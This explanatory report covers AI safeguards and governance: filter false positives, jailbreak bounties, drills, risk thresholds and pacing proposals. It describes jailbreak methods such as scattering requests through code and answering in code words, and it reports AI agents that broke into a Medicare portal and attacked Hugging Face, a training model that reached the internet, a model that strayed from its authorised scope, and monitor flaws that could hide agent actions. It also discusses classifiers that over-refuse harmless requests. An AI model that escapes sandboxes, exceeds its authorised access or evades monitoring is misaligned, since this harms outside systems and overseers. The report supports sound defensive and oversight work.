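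Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The company said its filters would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, as Claburn reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026), and users soon complained about refusals of harmless questions. The 5% figure counts sessions and covers several subjects, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges in the earlier trial.

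### Speech, research and privacy

Most of these tests concern chemical and biological weapons, where people broadly agree on what counts as harmful. The experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey thought filtering suited these risks and cybersecurity risks because developers can define the harmful content fairly clearly. They were much more sceptical of filtering as a measure against bias and threats to democracy.

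Filtering is also difficult because some harmful content is hard to define, and better training data would not solve that. Anthropic's method starts from a written list of permitted and restricted content. A chemist can write such a list for nerve agents, but no expert can write one for political persuasion that all parties would accept. A false news story and an honest opinion piece may use the same sentences, and a message's harm can depend on whether it is true or how many copies someone sends. Some experts therefore wanted clear definitions of harm and published rules about what companies filter, and some feared that overzealous filters would restrict free speech.

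Several experts also doubted that filters would stop sophisticated or determined actors, and the earlier figures on repeated attempts support this doubt. These experts thought filters might work better against average users. That would still be useful, since a chatbot could help novices most.

Wrongful blocks mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles harmful work. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A toxicologist could therefore be refused often even if the average refusal rate is 0.05% and most people are almost never refused.

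Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 while it continued to work on a more precise one. Most users got the model sooner, but biology researchers had more questions blocked. Vetted access can relieve some of this problem.

Privacy is harder to protect, since a filter has to examine everything to find a few harmful messages. Anthropic's checks on its recent Opus models cover every request and everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Many users may accept this checking because software does it, but a person reading a flagged conversation is more intrusive. With the single filter in the example, staff who reviewed every flag would read a million innocent messages to find 990 harmful ones. If two filters had to agree before flagging a message,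 staff would read about 1,000 innocent messages to find 980 harmful ones.

Anthropic also considers signs of an account's trustworthiness when it tries to reduce wrongful blocks. This makes statistical sense because a flag is more likely to be correct among accounts where harmful messages are more common. But the company has to know more about its users to do this, so some will get fewer refusals but have less privacy.

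## Bug bounties and safety drills

Developers learn how often their filters fail mainly from people's attempts to break them. A bug bounty pays outsiders to make these attempts, and a safety drill tests whether staff could cope if one succeeded. How useful either is depends on how well developers fix the problems it reveals.

### How a bounty works

A developer first sets a bounty's scope by deciding what outsiders may attack and what counts as success. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) accepts only universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anyone who finds an ordinary security hole in Anthropic's computer systems has to report it through another channel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had an even narrower scope. Testers could attack GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They needed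 a single prompt that got answers to all five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

A bug bounty with a narrow scope, such as universal jailbreaks, directs testers to the most dangerous flaws. Someone planning a weapon would need many answers, and a universal jailbreak would save them from finding a new trick for each one. But testers have no financial reason to look for flaws outside the scope, however serious.

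The reward has to be worth the effort. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it was raising its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turning its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme.

Testers also need legal protection, because asking a model for help with weapons normally breaks its terms of use. Without permission, they could lose their accounts or face legal action. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a copy of its most advanced model and filters, and they may use it only for authorised attacks.

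A safe harbour is a broader promise not to punish good-faith research. Uuk and colleagues listed legal safe harbours under a separate measure, access for vetted researchers. One of their experts suggested combining safe harbours, bounties and whistleblower protections. This package would help people a bounty leaves out, such as a researcher who comes across a jailbreak without having joined the programme.

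Developers triage each report by deciding whether the flaw is real, new and serious. This is difficult for jailbreaks because an answer can look alarming and still be useless. Sharma and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with a marking scheme based on what an unprotected model would write. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's answers.

Some testers exploited the marking by getting the model to write very long answers, which earned points through volume, or by rewording questions until they seemed harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the marking was probably the weakest part of the system under attack, and that many high-scoring answers would have helped a misuser much less than their scores indicated.

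The last steps are repair and disclosure. In ordinary software security, a tester can often publish a flaw once the company has fixed it. Anthropic's testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after it has been fixed. They are allowed to say that the programme exists and that they take part in it.

### What testers have found

In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against a filter it had not yet released. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours looking for jailbreaks, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or roughly $20 an hour.

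The testers submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Nine included answers that detailed for more than six questions. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, but only four succeeded on the hardest.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had installed the filter. After the classifier correctly flagged a harmful answer, the surrounding software still delivered up to 128 more tokens. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed this flaw. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing measures both separately and together, partly because components that work in isolation can fail in combination.

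In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version of the filter to the public for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

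The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them and investigated people who kept triggering them.

Later bounty rounds tested the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared. As before, an attack counted as a serious flaw if it worked on more than five of eight questions.

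| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | None with an unprotected model's level of detail |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | None |

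Testing of the separate classifiers exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, such as computer code, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in riddles or code words. Cunningham and colleagues developed the exchange classifier in response to both weaknesses.

The researchers also measured how much such tricks reduce the accuracy of the model's answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in normal use, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Someone who jailbreaks the model may therefore get worse advice than it could otherwise provide. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy even less.

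OpenAI has published the terms of its biology bounties but little about their results. After releasing GPT-5, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. Its announcements for GPT-5.5 and the permanent programme also give rules and rewards but no results. Since testers at both companies sign non-disclosure agreements, the public must rely mostly on what the companies choose to report.

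### Estimating the flaws nobody found

A developer can estimate how many flaws remain unreported by having two groups of testers attack the same version of a system independently, then comparing the flaws they find. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults the reviewers of a program missed.

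Suppose the first group finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and ten flaws appear on both lists. The second group found ten of the first group's 20, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. If its 15 flaws are half of the total, there are 30. In general, if the groups find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is:

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the groups found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unfound.

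With numbers this small, the estimate is very sensitive to chance. The table shows how it changes if the groups still find 20 and 15 flaws but have two more or two fewer in common.

| Flaws in common | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5 | 27 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 2 |

The estimate also assumes that the two groups find flaws independently. Testers who think alike violate this assumption because they tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a system has 40 flaws, and one group finds 20 while the other finds 15. If their findings are independent, the groups will have seven or eight flaws in common on average. If both groups read the same forums and try the same tricks first, they might have ten in common. The developer would then estimate a total of 30 flaws. Because the groups have found 25 different flaws between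 them, the developer would expect five more, although 15 remain.

There may be flaws that neither group can find. Suppose a system has 30 flaws that ordinary testers can find and another 30 that only a specialist would think of. Two groups of ordinary testers could again find 20 and 15 flaws, with ten in common. The estimate of 30 would be right for the flaws ordinary testers can find but would leave out the other 30.

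Something similar happened with the design that used a small classifier followed by a larger one. The bounty turned up no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with the help of automated tools. More participants like those in the bounty might not have found them. A developer would probably learn more from a second group with different skills, but the estimated total number of flaws would then be too high instead of too low, because groups that look in different places find few of the same flaws even when few remain.

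Confidentiality rules help the estimate in one way, because testers who cannot share methods are less likely to copy one another. Fast repairs make estimating harder, because the second group cannot find flaws that the developer fixed before it started, which shrinks the overlap between the two groups' findings. The developer therefore has to leave known flaws in a test copy for a while and count duplicate reports, even if it pays only for new ones.

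### Doubts about bounties

Several experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought bounties had proved useful in cybersecurity and were a cheap way to draw on many people's knowledge. The payments in Anthropic's tests came to $20 an hour, and few companies could hire skilled testers at that rate. Other experts doubted that bounties would do much to reduce CBRN risks or threats to critical infrastructure.

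One objection was that bounties begin after release, which may be too late for some risks. This is true of some programmes, but developers can also run bounties before release. OpenAI opened its GPT-5 bounty after releasing the model, and Anthropic's permanent programme tests filters already in use. However, Anthropic tested its 2024 prototype before release and later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in an updated filter that was not yet in general use. A bounty before release takes time and involves fewer people than will attack the model afterwards, so developers have good reason to run one at each stage.

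The experts also worried that a bounty might teach people how to get around the measures. Developers reduce this danger by vetting applicants and requiring secrecy. For the 2024 bounty, Anthropic also chose questions whose answers would not themselves be dangerous. In its current programme, it gives accepted testers a set of harmful biology questions, so it has to rely more on vetting.

If a developer keeps a jailbreak secret and it also works on another company's model, that company cannot fix the problem until it learns of it. Publishing the method would also reveal it to attackers, so sharing it privately between developers seems better than either full publication or silence.

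One expert warned of a false sense of security, and Anthropic's public test shows how easily one could arise. If the test had lasted five days instead of seven, the company would have reported that none of 339 people could clear all eight levels. The time each tester spends also matters. Active testers in the 2024 bounty spent about 26 hours each on average, while the people who found universal jailbreaks in the later test of separate classifiers needed an average of 27 hours. Some testers may give up before then if the reward seems out of reach, and someone trying to misuse the model for a different motive may carry on for longer.

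A bug bounty can also test the layers behind the filter. Anthropic uses its programme to check whether its monitoring detects the testers' attacks. A jailbreak that sets off an alarm is less dangerous than one that goes undetected, because staff have a chance to respond. A drill can test whether they would respond well.

### What a drill rehearses

Uuk and colleagues asked experts about regular drills for foreseeable, fast-moving emergencies. A company needs a response plan before it can run a drill. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes such a plan, and a drill could test each of its steps.

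The first step is to detect the incident. OpenAI may learn of it from automated monitoring, its own employees, users, regulators or the press. In a drill, organisers could place a fake warning in the monitoring system on a Saturday night and time how long the warning takes to reach someone who understands it.

Staff then decide how serious the incident is and which teams need to know. A drill can show whether they agree on its severity and whether anyone present has the authority to act. These decisions are hardest when the evidence is incomplete, because withdrawing a model over a false alarm would disrupt every customer who relies on it.

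OpenAI's response teams then investigate and contain the incident. They might block a group of accounts, turn off a feature such as web access, restrict the model to certain customers or withdraw it. Rehearsing this could expose obstacles. For example, the model may run on another company's cloud service, and the person who can switch it off there may be on holiday.

Finally, OpenAI checks whether the law requires a report and whether it should contact anyone else. It may also hold a retrospective to record what went wrong. Drills need a retrospective too, because the problems they reveal will still be there in a real emergency unless someone fixes them.

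Many drills are tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented emergency without touching any real system. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two on AI security incidents in 2024, with companies and other government agencies. It drew on both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and government should share information about such incidents. The playbook does not show that anyone would now respond faster. AI companies have published much more about their bounties than about their drills, so a real incident in 2026 is a better test of how well a response works.

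### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test had to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

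The agent had found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so filters and identity checks for customers would not have stopped it. A bounty for biology jailbreaks would not have found the problem either.

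| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia alerts the national cyber agency | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

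Most news reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, and count 84 days until the email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, which also fits the timeline after adjusting for time zones.

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs for misbehaviour, then took about four more weeks to tell the victim, Services Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". In the meantime, Services Australia could not repair a flaw it did not know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Checking first makes some sense, since warning possible victims of every unconfirmed suspicion would waste their time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional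 warning and followed it with details.

The email went to a public address for reports of security flaws. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, admitted the agency could manage the inbox better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

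Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Under the framework, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. This is reasonable for publication, because describing an unrepaired flaw in public would help attackers, but it does not justify delaying a private warning to the victim.

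Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it responds to AI-related cyber incidents and to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. The findings will inform the AI legislation the government plans for 2027.

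### What a drill could have changed

A drill would probably have helped most with the four-week delay between discovery and warning. If OpenAI's staff had rehearsed a breach of a foreign government's website, they would have had to decide how much evidence they needed before warning the victim, and whom to call. They might also have found that they had no better contact than a public inbox. People can write a step called "external reporting" into a plan without noticing this gap.

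Services Australia could have run a simple test by sending its own inbox a realistic warning and timing how long the news took to reach senior officials. In the real case, this took nine days. A joint exercise would have been even more useful because the delays on the two sides added up.

A drill would have helped less with the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about the breach, because practice in responding only helps once someone raises the alarm. Organisers could have planted signs of a fake breach in the logs to test whether anyone was looking, but if nobody was, the remedy would have been better monitoring.

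Experts in the survey thought drills would work best for sudden emergencies, such as cyberattacks or CBRN incidents, and less well for slow problems, such as bias or damage to democracy. Some added that realistic scenarios for slow problems are hard to invent. The Medicare breach only partly fits this division. The break-in was sudden, but nobody raised an alarm, and the delays came from routine steps that took weeks. Companies that rehearse only dramatic emergencies could miss such failures.

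For slower harms, a company could still rehearse deciding when to act. Staff might receive six months of invented complaints about biased answers and say when they would change the model or tell a regulator. This would test their judgement more than their speed, and would be closer to a planning exercise than to a drill as the survey defined it.

Drills can create false confidence too, especially when staff know the date and the scenario in advance. The experts suggested independent oversight, although a couple doubted that regulators had the expertise for it. An observer needs little expertise, however, to record how many minutes passed before someone restricted the model and whether the obstacles from the last drill are still there.

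One expert thought drills might be "too little, too late" for certain risks. This objection is strongest for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw. The developer can still rehearse warning the people who would have to deal with the consequences.

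## Risk thresholds and prohibited uses

A drill can show how quickly a company could withdraw a model, but somebody still has to decide when to withdraw it. A company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable, so developers and regulators try to set risk thresholds, the conditions for such decisions, in advance. Prohibited uses are also set in advance, but they limit what people may do with a model.

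### Compute, capability and risk

The simplest thresholds count the computing operations that go into training, like the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ for systemic risk. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

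That is just under the EU's threshold. If the model were trained on 17 trillion tokens, it would be just over the threshold but hardly more dangerous. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. A developer can also get a more capable model from the same amount of computing power by using better data or methods.

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas, one of which is biology and chemistry. Models at the High level need sufficient safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. OpenAI has a separate framework for complying with EU and Californian law, which depends on the legal compute thresholds, so one company can use both capability and compute thresholds.

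Some people want a stricter kind of capability threshold, a "red line" that no model may cross, whatever safeguards it has. A few participants in an OECD public consultation suggested setting one at the ability of a model to copy itself without human help.

A threshold can also apply to risk itself. For example, a regulator might refuse any model with more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. Such a threshold needs both a probability and a severity. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's legal framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That definition gives a severity but no probability, so a developer could not use it alone to decide whether a model is safe enough.

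People ultimately care about risk, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. One participant in the OECD consultation said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Capability thresholds are a compromise, since testers can at least observe what a model does.

### From a threshold to a decision

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a basic procedure in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular measures at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if those measures are not in place.

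A useful threshold requires a threat model, which is an account of how a capability could lead to harm. If the worry is that novices could make a weapon, the threshold should depend on the steps at which novices usually fail. A model that answers exam questions very well but cannot help with those steps might be below the threshold.

The developer then tests the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that company policies share an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities. A model can seem weak when testers give it no tools or when it refuses their questions. A misuser with a jailbreak and more patience would then get more out of it than the tests suggested.

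The developer then weighs the measures against the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on each, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. The leaders can reject this advice. If the measures are too weak for the capabilities, the developer has to strengthen them, restrict the release or halt.

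A threshold therefore governs the other layers by determining how strong they have to be. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century, and a model with no measures would add 0.2. If the risk is proportional to the share of attacks that get through, the share the layers may let through is:

limit ÷ risk without measures = 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 5%

Two independent layers that each miss 20% of attacks together let through 4%, which may be good enough for the current model. If the next model would add 0.5 attacks a year without measures, and the threshold is 0.01 a year, the layers can let through at most 2%. The same two layers would no longer be enough, even though they work as well as before. A third layer that misses half of the attacks that reach it would bring the total down to 2%.

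Adding layers cannot keep reducing the risk indefinitely if the layers share a weakness. A model that would add two attacks a year without measures needs layers that let through no more than 0.5% of attacks. In the earlier example of common-cause failure, about 1% got through however many layers the developer added. That developer has to remove the shared weakness or halt, and with a threshold it learns this before the release instead of after an attack.

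### What 166 experts thought of thresholds

Researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD asked experts about thresholds in autumn 2024. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). All questions were optional, and only about 115 people answered the questions about what a company should do after crossing a threshold.

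| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Different types of threshold should use different metrics | 1.13 |
| Panels of several interested parties should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Companies should pause if they cross a capability threshold and cannot put adequate measures in place | 0.83 |
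| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted several types of threshold because each suits a different decision. They agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk (1.20). They were more willing to use it to pick out models for closer testing (0.68). Capability thresholds could then show whether a model needs more measures (1.21), and risk estimates could inform the decision to release it.

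Compute thresholds divided the experts more than anything else in the survey. People from the private sector tended to oppose using them to select models for scrutiny, with an average of −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Company staff were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, averaging 0.50 compared with 1.33 for the others. They may be resisting outside oversight, because regulators can check compute without trusting a company's tests, or they may know best how loosely compute corresponds to danger.

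Pausing was almost as divisive. Experts preferred the first of the table's two statements about it, the only one that limits the pause to cases where adequate measures are missing. They may have seen a pause as a last resort for when the other layers are not enough. They also agreed (1.13) that it is unclear which measures would be adequate for which capabilities. That uncertainty weakens any threshold, since a company can cross it and then argue that its existing measures are enough.

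The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and its designers acknowledge that it may have implied they were. Some participants questioned them anyway because the methods for measuring risk are so poor.

### Would companies halt?

Many of the experts Uuk and colleagues consulted in 2024 doubted that companies would halt development when a model crossed a threshold. This doubt was hard to test at the time. Over the next two years, the leading companies all had written policies, and in August 2025 METR listed commitments to halt among the elements these policies shared.

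Those commitments had exceptions. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable measures. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

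The experts' doubts looked well founded in February. Several companies' decisions later in the year complicate the picture.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition |
| August | OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Measures had to catch up after a model attacked outside systems |
| September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with limits | Astra reached the Critical cyber level |
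| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

OpenAI's August pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety. A threshold played some part, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework to Astra approaching the Critical level.

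According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the stricter monitoring that came with the pause added about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, the process had to stop. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August.

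After Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI still released it in September but limited its most dangerous capabilities to vetted users. This is consistent with the procedure, which calls for a halt only if the measures are inadequate. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, tested the model and judged the measures, and almost nobody in the 2025 survey thought a company should even set thresholds alone.

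Less than three weeks later, a research model in training found a way around the barrier between it and the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the model used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

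The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, is the clearest case of a company dropping a planned release because of its own tests. It delayed the line of models only briefly, as some approved customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

Companies did halt in 2026, although many experts had doubted they would. But OpenAI's halts lasted only days or weeks, and more often followed incidents or worrying test results than a model crossing a preset threshold. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, with limited outside checks. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the measures it used, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

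### Moving the checkpoint into training

Several of these incidents happened inside the developer's own systems before release, so checking a threshold only before launch would have been too late. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company wants these documents to eventually become full safety cases, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

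OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, calls the same approach defence in depth. It covers model alignment (training a model to behave as people intend), isolated environments, measures that block actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the company divides these measures among research, internal use and public release. Models are now trained without a live internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

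OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. According to IT之家, the control sits in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built a shutdown into its own project. This makes a halt much easier to carry out, but somebody still has to order it, and that decision will be difficult when the evidence is unclear and stopping is expensive.

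OpenAI has chosen to accept that safety cases slow its releases. Without a law or an agreement, it could choose differently next year.

### Proposals to pace development

By September, some company leaders wanted rules that would bind their rivals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his idea of checkpoints. When a model reached a capability threshold, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before advancing or releasing it. Companies would use the extra time to improve operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

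In November, Amodei (2026) followed with five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits; outside evaluators who work inside the companies; a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors; and regulators who can control the pace of frontier AI development. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might take the lead.

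La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains that, under the fifth principle, regulators could block the training or release of a model above a capability threshold if its risk controls were not strong enough. This would move the final decision from the company to an authority that does not profit from the release.

Under the speed limit, a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait sets a minimum time between generations of models, however fast AI makes the rest of the work. At most about four generations a year could each contribute to the next with a 90-day wait, or about six with a 60-day wait. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, which would allow about 26 and hardly slows development at today's pace. Freedom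 Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic exempts safety research from the wait.

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. Amodei says no safety incident caused the delay. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, but La Nación's summary of the same essay does not mention this.

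OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that their measures were sufficient before passing each threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argues that common standards would let cautious companies slow down without falling behind competitors. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) notes that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause.

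To measure progress towards these thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next, then over N tokens its perplexity is:

exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half. Perplexity falls fairly smoothly as models improve, which makes it attractive for setting a series of thresholds.

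Perplexity is harder to compare between companies because their models may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one quarter, but one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each. Their perplexities on that word are 4 and 2, although they predict it equally well. Companies could agree on a correction, such as averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to agree on the text they test on.

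OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, adds that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Experts in the 2025 survey agreed more strongly with the statement on outside verification than with any other, but perplexity does not yet meet that standard.

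### What the critics say about pacing

Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, made a similar objection to Amodei's plan in Business Standard. He noted that Amodei concedes the capability measures needed for blocking models are still in development, and argued that nobody can enforce such a block until they exist. This objection is strong against the fifth principle but weaker against the waiting period, because an inspector can count days, although the law would still have to define which models advance the frontier.

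Desai also suspects that leading companies want barriers they can define themselves, to protect them from cheaper Chinese rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, agreed that large companies would end up writing the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, he also worries that everything would depend on the regulator, and that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy but none on making the officials trustworthy. The surveyed experts preferred a panel of several parties, which would reduce this danger but probably decide more slowly.

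Other critics think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but expects companies to game them, and says that Anthropic already wrote one framework for Californian law alongside its own policy. He adds that big developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests by law would change little unless bad results had consequences. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have given embedded evaluators less than the promised "employee-like" access to protect their trade secrets.

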